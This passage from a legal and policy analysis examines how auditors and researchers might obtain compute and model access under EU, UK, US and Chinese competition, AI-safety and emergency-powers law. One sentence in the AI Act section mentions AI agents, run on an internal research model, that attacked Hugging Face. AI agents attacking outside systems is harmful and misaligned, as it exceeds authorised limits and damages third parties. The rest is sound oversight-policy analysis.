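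The guidelines cover refusals to supply and restrictions on access in separate sections. In *Slovak Telekom* (2021), the Court of Justice held that the *Bronner* conditions don't apply when a dominant company grants access on unfair terms, since a court can then correct the terms without forcing the company into a new relationship. A dominant developer that gave an auditor access but capped queries too tightly for useful testing might therefore be easier to challenge than one that refused access outright. The auditor would still have to show that the cap harmed competition.

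### Customers who depend on a smaller supplier

EU law lets countries apply stricter rules than Article 102 to a company acting alone. Germany and France have such rules, which protect firms that depend on a supplier even if the supplier isn't dominant.

Section 20 of Germany's competition act applies when a business has no sufficient and reasonable alternative to a supplier that is clearly more powerful. The supplier then can't unfairly obstruct the business, or treat it worse than similar customers without an objective reason. A court can award damages or order supply. Until 2021 only small and medium-sized businesses could use this rule, but now any business can.

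In 1975 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied an earlier version of this rule to Rossignol, a ski maker. Skiers could easily buy other brands, but a sports shop that didn't stock Rossignol risked looking second-rate. The court considered the shop's alternatives rather than Rossignol's market share.

German law also recognises dependence caused by a shortage, an idea that goes back to the oil crisis. A regular customer may be unable to switch because every other supplier is saving its stock for its own regulars. This fits compute well. An evaluation firm that has rented 500 chips for two years might be able to demand a fair share of what is left, while a newcomer has no such history to rely on. A shortage is also when an American court would be most likely to accept that the provider had other uses for the chips.

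German law also makes joint dominance easier to prove. It presumes that three or fewer companies are dominant together if their combined share reaches 50%. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would exceed that threshold if their German shares resemble their European ones. The companies can rebut the presumption by showing that they compete seriously with one another, and they could cite the market's 55% growth in a year as evidence.

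In France, Article L. 420-2 of the Commercial Code forbids a company to abuse a customer's or supplier's economic dependence on it, and lists refusal to sell as a possible abuse. The ban applies only if the abuse could affect competition, so harm to the dependent company alone isn't enough. In 2020 the French competition authority fined Apple €1.1 billion, partly because independent shops specialising in Apple products had trouble getting stock that Apple's own stores had. An appeal court later cut the total to about €372 million but upheld the finding on dependence.

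Another French rule makes a business pay damages if it ends an established commercial relationship without enough written notice. The firm with 500 chips could argue that 30 days was too short after two years. If it won, it would normally recover the profit it lost during the notice period it should have had, but it wouldn't get the chips back.

### The Digital Markets Act and the cloud

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) puts special duties on "gatekeepers", large digital companies that many businesses rely on to reach their customers. Regulators don't have to prove that a company is dominant before these duties apply. A company normally qualifies if it has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, along with 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Cloud providers had escaped these duties because they sell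 mostly through business contracts, which makes individual users hard to count.

The Act also lets the Commission designate a company below those thresholds after an investigation. On December 8, 2026, it designated Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure, the first cloud services to come under the Act. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* says that they are the two largest cloud providers in the EU and have led the market for nearly two decades. It adds that many businesses use them to serve consumers, that proprietary technical features make switching hard, and that heavy investment in AI services is reinforcing businesses' dependence on them.

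Both companies have six months to comply, so until early June 2027. These are the duties most likely to matter to an auditor or researcher:

| Article | What AWS and Azure have to do | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| 5(6) | Let users report the provider's breaches of law to authorities and courts | Protects a researcher who complains to a regulator about the provider |
| 6(2) | Not use business customers' non-public data to compete with them | Protects an evaluation firm whose provider sells its own safety tests |
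| 6(6) | Not restrict users from switching between software and services reached through the cloud | Helps a customer use another company's testing tools |
| 6(9) | Let users export their data continuously and free of charge | Helps a researcher move transcripts to another provider |
| 6(13) | Not impose disproportionate general conditions for ending the service | Helps a customer leave |

Kirkwood identifies Articles 6(6) and 6(9) as two provisions that apply directly to the cloud, and notes that the Act's drafters wrote few of the others with cloud services in mind.

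Article 6(12) of the Digital Markets Act comes closest to a duty to serve. It requires a gatekeeper to set fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions for business users' access to its app stores, search engines and social networks. It doesn't cover cloud services, so AWS and Azure can still choose their customers.

Article 6(7) does not require a gatekeeper to supply computing time. It gives some businesses free access to the same hardware features that the gatekeeper uses for its own services, but only for interoperability, which the Act defines as the ability to exchange information and use it. That definition covers connecting a testing tool to Azure, but not using eight chips for a fortnight.

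A customer who wants to stay with AWS probably can't rely on Article 6(13) to challenge AWS's right to end the agreement with 30 days' notice. The customer could call that right disproportionate, but according to the Act's preamble, the rule is meant to stop gatekeepers from making it hard for users to unsubscribe.

The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these duties, and up to 20% for repeated breaches. Amazon called the designation wrong in fact and law and said it would appeal, according to *欧盟将两美企列为首批云计算服务“守门人”企业* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a report by China's Xinhua news agency. Microsoft objected that the Commission had left out Google despite the growing market power of Google's cloud and AI products. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend the duties. In 2024, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, failed to persuade the EU's General Court to suspend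 its own designation.

The Commission opened another inquiry alongside these two investigations in November 2025, and is still examining whether the Act's duties suit the cloud. This inquiry could matter more to researchers than the designations, because Article 12 lets the Commission extend a duty that covers only some kinds of platform to others. The Commission could in principle apply the fair-access rule to cloud services without a new statute.

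Even that might not cover a researcher who rents compute, because Article 6(12) protects business users, whom the Act defines as people using a platform to provide goods or services to end users. A researcher who only runs experiments is probably an end user. Fair general conditions might also allow a ban on malware research, as long as the provider applied it evenly and had a good reason.

### The Data Act makes it easier to leave

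The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, covers cloud providers of every size, including Google and CoreWeave. A provider can't require more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must keep the customer's data retrievable for at least another 30 days after that. From January 12, 2027, providers can't charge for switching. GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) points out that this deadline is separate from the one for the two gatekeepers.

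Switching fees are small for a researcher who rents computing power. At a typical price of nine cents a gigabyte, moving the retrained 140-gigabyte model out of a cloud costs about $13. The Act is much more useful to a customer whose large system is built around one provider's proprietary tools.

It also depends on the customer having another provider to move to. The new provider has to cooperate in good faith once a move is under way, but nothing obliges it to sign a contract with the customer. The switching rules also don't stop the old provider from ending the service.

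### Britain's cloud inquiry

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025. It found that AWS and Microsoft each received roughly 30% to 40% of British spending on basic computing infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. Technical barriers and fees for moving data out deterred customers from switching, and Microsoft's software licences made it harder for AWS and Google to compete. The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving both AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", the British counterpart to gatekeeper status.

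In March 2026, AWS and Microsoft agreed to act on data fees and interoperability. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) said it would investigate whether Microsoft has strategic market status in business software, rather than investigate cloud services first. Like the Data Act, these steps are aimed at existing customers.

Strategic market status could help outsiders more than the EU's designation, because the CMA can order a company with that status to trade on fair and reasonable terms. The CMA would have to write such an order for the cloud and decide whether it covered new customers. Without an order, a researcher who is refused compute can rely only on Britain's ordinary ban on abuse of dominance, and market shares of 30% to 40% are borderline for dominance. British courts generally follow *Bronner*, which predates Brexit, but they can choose whether to follow the post-Brexit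 *Android Auto* ruling.

### The renting researcher in Germany

Suppose the researcher lives in Berlin, and AWS refuses to rent her the eight-chip server because some of the tests ask Llama for malware. Neither the Digital Markets Act nor the Data Act gives her a right to rent it. A claim under Article 102 fails unless AWS is dominant, alone or with others.

The researcher might be able to use the German presumption of joint dominance to show that AWS is dominant. AWS would then have to defend the refusal as fair, and it could point to the risk of malware, the small size of the order or a shortage of chips. The refusal would be harder to defend if AWS rented similar servers to security companies for the same kind of work, because German law also forbids a dominant company from treating similar businesses differently without an objective reason.

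That argument requires the researcher to be a business. Someone who sells safety reports probably qualifies, while an academic funded by a grant may not. In *FENIN* (2006), the Court of Justice held that buying supplies for a non-economic purpose is not itself an economic activity, although German courts have sometimes taken a broader view.

Section 20 doesn't require the supplier to be dominant, but it does require the customer to depend on the supplier, and a new customer running a downloadable model on a standard server doesn't depend on AWS. A small testing company would have the best claim if it had built its tools around AWS's proprietary features and lost its account halfway through a paid project. It could cite the Commission's finding that those features make switching difficult. A German court can order supply before a full trial if waiting would cause serious harm, but a judge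 would first ask the Berlin researcher why another provider's eight chips wouldn't do.

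## Do AI safety laws give auditors access, and who must supply the compute?

Some laws now require AI developers to let outsiders examine their models or safety practices, but no AI safety law described here requires cloud providers to supply compute to auditors. The European Commission can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. An Illinois law that takes effect in January 2027 requires the largest developers to have annual outside audits, while California and New York rely mainly on published documents. Only the EU's voluntary Code of Practice includes explicit commitments on compute for evaluators.

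| Instrument | Who can demand access | To what | Who has to comply | Maximum penalty | Compute for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, or experts it appoints | Documents, the model, source code | Developers of general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No rule |
| EU Code of Practice | Qualified outside evaluators | Several versions of the model | Developers that sign | None of its own | "Adequate" amount for evaluation teams |
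| California SB 53 | Nobody | Developers publish documents and report to the state | Large frontier developers | $1 million per violation | No rule |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | Much the same as California | Large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No rule |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | Evidence of compliance | Large frontier developers | State civil penalties | No known rule |
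| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | Safety controls | Six companies | None | No known commitment |
| China's generative AI rules | Government regulators | Training data, algorithms, technical help | Companies serving the Chinese public | Suspension of the service | Possibly, as "necessary" technical support |

### The European Commission's power to test a model

The EU AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of tasks. It puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning dangers large enough to affect the whole EU market. A model presumably belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models have to evaluate them, try to make them misbehave and reduce the risks.

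Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model if that information isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests and can request access through an API or other technical means. A developer that intentionally or negligently refuses faces a fine under Article 101. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the fine could reach €600 million.

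Auditors can't start this process themselves. They need the Commission to open an evaluation and appoint them.

The Act also doesn't say how much compute the developer must provide, although an order to open the API means supplying some. If the developer capped the Commission's expert at 1,000 queries a day, planned tests that need 200,000 queries would take 200 days. The Commission could argue that this isn't really access, because Article 101 penalizes a developer for not making the model available for an evaluation, and this evaluation couldn't be done in a reasonable time. The developer would answer that it has opened the model and that the Act sets no speed. Article 92 leaves the practical arrangements to implementing rules, which would be the natural place to set a minimum amount of compute and say who pays for it.

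The outside auditor has another problem. The model in that case is unreleased, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Commission's guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main training run, so the Commission can argue that a developer preparing a release already has duties. That argument is much weaker for a model the developer plans to keep to itself, such as the internal research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

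The Commission gained these enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. Its first cases will probably involve models released since August 2025, because developers have until August 2, 2027 to make older models comply. These cases may not become public for some time, since the Commission's AI Office can start with a "structured dialogue" about a developer's internal testing before it asks for access.

### Compute in the Code of Practice

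Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the relevant one here, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories can show more easily that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while other developers have to show it by their own methods.

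Under the chapter, signatories commit to giving their evaluation teams enough compute to run long tests, run tests in parallel and repeat them. The teams should also get enough time, engineering help and access, including access to the model's internal values and a version with few safeguards where the tests need them. Signatories also agree to have qualified outsiders test their models, unless a model is no riskier than one they have already assessed or they search properly and find nobody suitable. The outsiders work under the same appendix as the internal teams, so they have a good argument that the compute commitment covers them too.

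The meaning of "adequate" is open to dispute. OpenAI could have called its investigators' original token limit adequate because it allowed a full pass through the transcripts, but the Code's references to parallel runs and repeats support the higher limit the investigators later received.

Under another commitment, management must ensure that the staff responsible for systemic risk get suitable people, money, information and compute. This comes closer than any statute here to helping the in-house team. A safety team that was denied 1% of the research compute could cite the commitment if it needed the chips to assess or reduce risks from the company's current models. Long-term research on controlling future systems fits the commitment less well. The team also couldn't enforce the commitment, because supervising these developers is the Commission's job.

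Once a model is on the market, signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They can do this through an API, on their premises, on hardware they supply, or by publishing the weights. Free API access to a closed model includes the compute. The developer of an open model meets this commitment once anyone can download the weights, so researchers who rent compute still have to find it themselves.

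Amazon and Microsoft signed the Code as developers of their own models, so their signatures don't commit AWS or Azure to helping anyone test a customer's model.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes how they approach "using third parties" to assess those risks. Before or when they release a new model, they must also publish the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

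A company could apparently comply by reporting that outsiders had almost no involvement. The Act doesn't let the state, an auditor or anyone else demand the model. It deals with compute only in its training threshold and in a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

But the framework can create a duty that the Act doesn't. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework promised outside auditors 100,000 chip-hours for each new model and the developer refused to provide them, only California's attorney general could sue for the penalty. The developer could change the promise for future models, as long as it published the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

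The penalty is small compared with some requests for compute. The in-house team's 6.3 million chip-hours would be worth about $19 million, so a developer that had promised them might find it cheaper to pay a single fine, though the attorney general could try to count several violations. A fine would do more to deter a developer from refusing a $400,000 audit.

SB 53 bars employers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents who tell the attorney general about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. A refusal to provide chips isn't enough by itself, but a safety team would have something to report if the employer's framework promised tests that the team couldn't run without them. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the employer has to prove by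 clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

The Act also removes one possible excuse for refusing an auditor. Making a model available mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so the developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report before giving an auditor access.

New York's amended RAISE Act uses much the same definitions and thresholds as California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither law requires an independent audit (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

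Illinois gives auditors access under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The bill also sets requirements for access, record-keeping and publication of the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with the California and New York laws, under which developers mostly assess themselves and disclose the results.

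Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls these "compliance audits", which may need very little compute. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that, before releasing a model, it will test whether the model can help with biological weapons. An auditor could read logs and interview staff to check that the tests took place. Rerunning the tests would give much better evidence that the results were right, but would use the developer's chips. A developer that wanted a cheap audit would argue that the logs are enough to show compliance. The auditor's best reply would be that logs alone can't verify a promise of *effective* testing, so the framework's wording matters here too.

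TechTarget's *Developers facing a patchwork of competing AI safety regulations* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California in September to explore requiring more independent oversight of developers. Oregon's governor has ordered officials to write criteria for third-party reviews. Neither order guarantees auditors compute.

### What could Washington require?

The closest thing to a federal audit law is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers to take part in an evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy before releasing advanced models. They would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and a developer that broke the rules would owe at least $1 million a day. The department owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers,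 so once it had the weights, it could run many of the tests without the developer's chips or a cloud provider's permission.

Senator John Hickenlooper's VET AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidelines for outside assessments. Other federal bills concern shutting models down, and TechTarget cites the Kill Switch Act, then pending in the House, as an example.

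For now, the federal government mostly relies on agreements with developers. According to EY, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, signed voluntary agreements with several developers in May 2026 for access to their models before release, and an executive order then formalised this kind of review. The White House announced another voluntary framework after meeting the largest AI companies in August, but kept the rulebook private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). An outside auditor therefore can't cite the rulebook to a developer as a precedent for how much compute a tester should get.

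### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to four layers of checks:

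1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding.

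Microsoft and Amazon, the two biggest cloud providers, have promised nothing under the accord. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed it, but neither company signed, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Google and SpaceX, which also rent out computing power, signed, but their commitments concern models they train and deploy themselves. SpaceX hasn't agreed to help with an audit of the Anthropic models on its chips in Memphis.

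The original accord had no timetable. In early December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company aims to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the audits have no completion deadline.

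A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who hasn't yet seen anything. The auditor may also have to start before the company has adopted the standards to audit against. The public commitments don't specify whether the auditor can query unreleased models, inspect weights or choose the tests, or who pays for the compute. Each company will decide these things in its own contract, so an auditor who wants a right to run tests has to negotiate it before accepting the job. An auditor who waits until the first refusal would have little leverage beyond threatening to resign.

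### China's duty to assist

China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, let regulators inspect services offered to the Chinese public. Article 19 requires the company to explain its training data and algorithms and to provide necessary technical and data support. Regulators who wanted to run tests could plausibly treat computing time as technical support. If a company refuses to correct a violation, regulators can suspend the service.

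This goes further than Article 92 of the EU Act by making the duty to help with the inspection explicit. The rules don't cover a model that a company or university develops without offering it to the public. They also give independent auditors and researchers no rights of their own.

China's Cybersecurity Law also covers cloud providers. It requires network operators to give technical support to police and state security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes. Those agencies could use the law to access a model on rented machines, but it wouldn't help an auditor working for anyone else.

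### What if the cloud provider objects?

Suppose a developer keeps a model on chips leased from a cloud provider. An outside auditor wants to inspect the weights and run 133,000 chip-hours of tests, and the developer agrees. The cloud provider refuses to give the auditor access to the machines. It says that its contract allows only the customer's own staff and agents to use them, and that some of the tests will look like cyberattacks.

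An auditor working under the White House accord has nothing to enforce against a cloud provider. The Illinois law puts the duty on the developer, which must still get its audit done if a provider refuses compute. If the Commission has appointed the auditor under Article 92, the request for access goes to the model's developer. Article 101 doesn't provide for fining the cloud provider, because the provider hasn't refused access to a model of its own.

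The developer might also escape a fine by showing that its refusal was neither intentional nor negligent. The Commission would argue that a developer with systemic-risk duties should have foreseen the need to admit auditors and negotiated the right to do so when it leased the machines. That argument is strong if the developer signed its lease after August 2026, and weaker if it signed before the Act existed.

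The cloud provider can't easily cite a chip shortage as a reason to refuse, because the developer already pays for the chips and the auditor's tests would displace the developer's own jobs. The provider can still object on security grounds or rely on the contract. It can also threaten to suspend the developer's account. That may work better than suing the auditor, because if the developer's product runs on the same cloud, a suspension could take it offline as well as delay the audit.

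The developer has several ways round the objection:

- It can give the auditor access through its API, if the tests don't require the weights.
- Its own staff can run the auditor's tests on the leased machines. The auditor then has to trust them to run the right model and report every result.
- It can copy the model to machines it owns or to another provider. The auditor keeps control of the tests, but the developer needs about 900 chips for six days and has to protect a second copy of the weights.
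- It can replace the provider altogether. In the EU, the Data Act would normally let it do this in about three months.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, whereas Google can audit Gemini on its own machines without a supplier's permission. A law that puts every duty on developers therefore works best for those that own their data centres.

### How banks get auditors into the cloud

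European financial law has dealt with a similar problem. Banks run important systems on rented machines, and regulators didn't want cloud providers to be able to keep inspectors out. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets terms that banks' contracts with these providers must include.

If a cloud service supports a critical or important function of a bank, the contract must give the bank, an auditor it appoints and its regulator unrestricted rights to access, inspect and audit the provider. Other contract terms can't obstruct those rights, and the provider must cooperate during on-site inspections. A cloud provider can refuse these terms, but a bank then can't lawfully use it for that work, so providers that want this business have to accept them.

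DORA also gives EU supervisors direct powers over providers that many financial firms depend on. In November 2025 they named 19 such companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors can demand information from these companies and inspect their premises. They can penalize a company that resists by up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. The maximum is about 0.5% of a year's turnover, well below the AI Act's 3%.

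The rules also cover subcontractors. If a bank buys a critical service from one company and that company runs it on another's machines, the subcontract must pass on the inspection rights. A bank that relied on an AI model for a critical function could therefore have the right to inspect both the developer and the developer's cloud provider.

An AI safety law could copy this by letting developers lease machines for frontier models only from providers that admit authorised auditors. The provider in the example above would then have accepted the auditor before the model arrived. But a safety auditor would need more than DORA provides, because bank audits check whether the provider's systems are secure and reliable. They don't entitle the auditor to 133,000 chip-hours of tests. The developer's lease would have to let auditors use the capacity the developer had already paid for.

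DORA also sensibly lets the bank and the provider agree on another way to give the same assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights. A cloud provider could similarly move an AI audit to an isolated group of machines, as long as the auditor could still run the whole test.

### Data for social media researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives independent researchers more access than any of the AI laws do. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, a national regulator can order these companies to give vetted researchers access to internal data for studying systemic risks. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge.

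The company can ask the regulator to change the request if it would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness, but it has to suggest another way to provide suitable data, and the regulator decides. This puts researchers in a much better position than having to persuade the company directly. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, including making it too hard for researchers to get public data.

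A rule like Article 40 for AI models could help an outside auditor but not a researcher who rents computing power, because Article 40 doesn't require anyone to provide computing power. This matters less for social media researchers, who can often study an exported dataset on a modest machine, than it would for someone studying a large model.

The DSA's rules for annual audits are closer to what AI auditors need. Article 37 requires the companies to pay for these audits and to give auditors the help they need to do them effectively and on time, including access to all relevant data and premises. An auditor who couldn't test a recommendation algorithm without the company's servers could reasonably argue that this help includes server time. The same wording in an AI statute would give auditors a much stronger claim to compute than a right to "access" alone.

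### How deep should an auditor's access go?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors far more access than today's laws require. Access would depend on the purpose of the audit, and could cover model internals, training processes, governance records, interviews with staff and "compute allocation". Records of how a company allocates its compute would let an auditor check a pledge like OpenAI's 20%, but access to them wouldn't by itself give the auditor any compute to use.

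They define four levels of assurance. At level one, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. They recommend level one for frontier AI in general, and say the companies closest to the state of the art should soon move to level two, where auditors see more private information and examine more of the organisation. At level four, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the methods for levels three and four aren't ready yet.

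The proposal has more than 40 authors, several of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could benefit from more demand for audits. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, and want to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the company they audit. Free API credits from that company are also a financial tie, especially if it can withdraw the credits when auditors ask awkward questions. Agreeing on a fixed compute budget before the audit starts would reduce the pressure to avoid such questions.

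They also want continuous monitoring between full audits, because a finding about an AI system can go out of date within days. Compute would then be an ongoing expense. If a typical review cost $400,000, as the investigation of OpenAI did, reviewing six major model releases a year would cost $2.4 million. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but it would be a large expense for most non-profit auditors.

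*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by a group led by Scott Singer, examines how to put laws like SB 53 into practice. Under this approach, the state trusts companies to design their own safety measures and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what they report. According to the study, California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and governments will want confidence that models have had proper safety tests before release. SB 53 alone gives California very little means of verification. Officials receive incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use, but the Act gives them no right to run the model to check the summaries.

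Developers object to deeper access mainly because it could expose their secrets and weaken security. A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, which may have cost billions of dollars to produce. Deeper access could also reveal details of the training methods to competitors and a full account of the model's weaknesses to attackers. Even with an ordinary API account, a competitor can collect a model's answers and use them to train its own model.

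Brundage and colleagues accept that much of this information should stay confidential. They suggest that only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could also summarise records that are too sensitive to share directly. Boards and some regulators could get the full report while the public gets a redacted one. SB 53 usefully requires a developer that removes trade secrets from the documents the law requires to describe and justify the removals and keep the originals for five years.

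These objections are much better reasons for limiting what an auditor can see than for limiting compute. Once a developer lets an auditor test a model on the developer's premises, doubling the number of chips usually reveals no new kind of secret. A very large number of answers could help someone copy the model, but the developer can keep the answers on site. On-site audits make the auditor more dependent on the developer for compute, because the auditor can't bring in 900 chips.

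## When can a government order compute to be supplied, or forbid its supply?

The US government can probably use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make a cloud provider fill the government's orders for computing time before other customers' orders. It could use that power to get computing time for an auditor it had hired, but auditors and researchers can't invoke the Act themselves. The European Union's emergency powers mostly cover chips and other goods, so they would do little for someone who needs to rent computing time. Sanctions and export controls can make it illegal to supply a researcher.

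### The Defense Production Act today

Title I of the Act lets the president require companies to put defence orders first, and lets him control the distribution of goods and services. Title III lets the government expand supply through loans, purchases and subsidies. That money could help build a public computing cluster, but Title III wouldn't require a company to rent out a cluster it already has. Title VII lets the government demand information.

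Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025, and agencies couldn't issue new priority contracts during that time. The law firm Haynes Boone thought agencies could arguably still place priority orders under some contracts they had already awarded. Congress then extended the Act to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

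A stopgap funding law signed in early September extended the Defense Production Act again, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. President Trump invoked the Act in late October to increase oil production (Jeyaretnam (2026), in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). But the stopgap funds the government only until December 11, 2026, and an agency planning a long series of safety tests can't assume that Congress will always renew the Act on time.

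### How an agency could reserve 900 chips

Suppose the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, wants to know whether a published model can help attackers break into power grids. Like the outside auditor, it needs about 900 chips for six days, and every cloud provider it asks is full. Under the Commerce Department's regulations and a 2012 executive order, it would go through these steps:

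1. The Department of Homeland Security determines in writing that the testing programme is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. (The Defense and Energy Departments do this for military and energy programmes.)
2. The Commerce Department, which handles most industrial goods and services under the Act, authorises a priority rating for the order.
3. The agency sends a cloud provider a signed order with the rating, a delivery date and a statement certifying that the order is for national defence use.
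4. The provider accepts or rejects the order in writing within 15 working days, or ten for the highest rating. In some emergencies it has only hours.
5. If it accepts, it delays ordinary customers as far as it needs to. It can't charge the agency more than it would charge for a comparable ordinary order.

A supplier that needs another company's goods or services to fill a priority order has to pass the priority rating on to that company. If the agency ordered extra API time from a developer that leases its chips from a cloud provider, the developer would have to place its own priority order with the provider. The provider then couldn't refuse the order merely because other customers had booked the capacity.

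Rented computing almost certainly counts as a service under the Act, which defines services to include any effort needed for national defence programmes. Rozenshtein (2026) says in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the government regularly uses priority orders for defence purchases, including software and IT services.

"National defence" is also broad. It covers military and energy production, homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, including computer systems. Tests of whether an AI model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks on the power grid easily count as national defence, but a test of whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women would be very hard to include.

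Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have stretched the definition to subsidise industries they favour. A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would emphasise public health in the definition but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, and the Senate had no matching bill by mid-August. The bill would make it harder to justify priority orders for routine testing before a model's release, though presidents declare national emergencies fairly freely and dozens are in force.

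### When can the supplier say no?

A cloud provider can't reject a priority order because ordinary customers have booked all its chips. It must reject the order if it can't deliver by the requested date, or if delivering would disrupt earlier orders with an equal or higher rating. It must then offer the earliest date it can manage.

The regulations also let a supplier refuse an order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms, if the supplier doesn't supply the item or service, or if it produces the item only for its own use and hasn't sold any for two years. The Commerce Department can override a refusal on any of these grounds.

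| What the agency orders | Supplier's best reason to refuse | Is it a good one? |
|---|---|---|
| 900 chips from a cloud provider | The tests break its acceptable use policy | Yes, if the policy clearly bans them and it applies the ban to everyone |
| API time on a released model | The same | Weaker for tests that ordinary customers may run |
| Time on a developer's private cluster | The cluster is only for its own use | Yes, if no outsider has bought time there for two years |
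| The weights of an unreleased model | It doesn't supply them | Yes |
| A released model without its usual filters | It doesn't supply that version | Weak if vetted customers can already buy it |

A provider's acceptable use policy therefore still matters when the customer is the government. CoreWeave, for example, requires written consent for malware research, and it could call that requirement a regular term of sale. An agency whose test involved malware would then have to get consent, change the test or ask the Commerce Department to override CoreWeave's objection.

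The Act may not let the government order a company to supply something it doesn't make. Rozenshtein reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security think the government can do this. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whose work Rozenshtein relies on, says that Congress should have stated such a power clearly if it wanted one. Courts have also become sceptical of agencies that find sweeping powers in ambiguous statutes. An agency would therefore have a much stronger legal case for ordering chips to test Llama than for ordering a developer to open up a model it has never released.

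A supplier that wilfully disobeys an order can face a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. One that thinks an order is unlawful would most likely comply under protest and ask a court to suspend it.

### A standing reserve of chips

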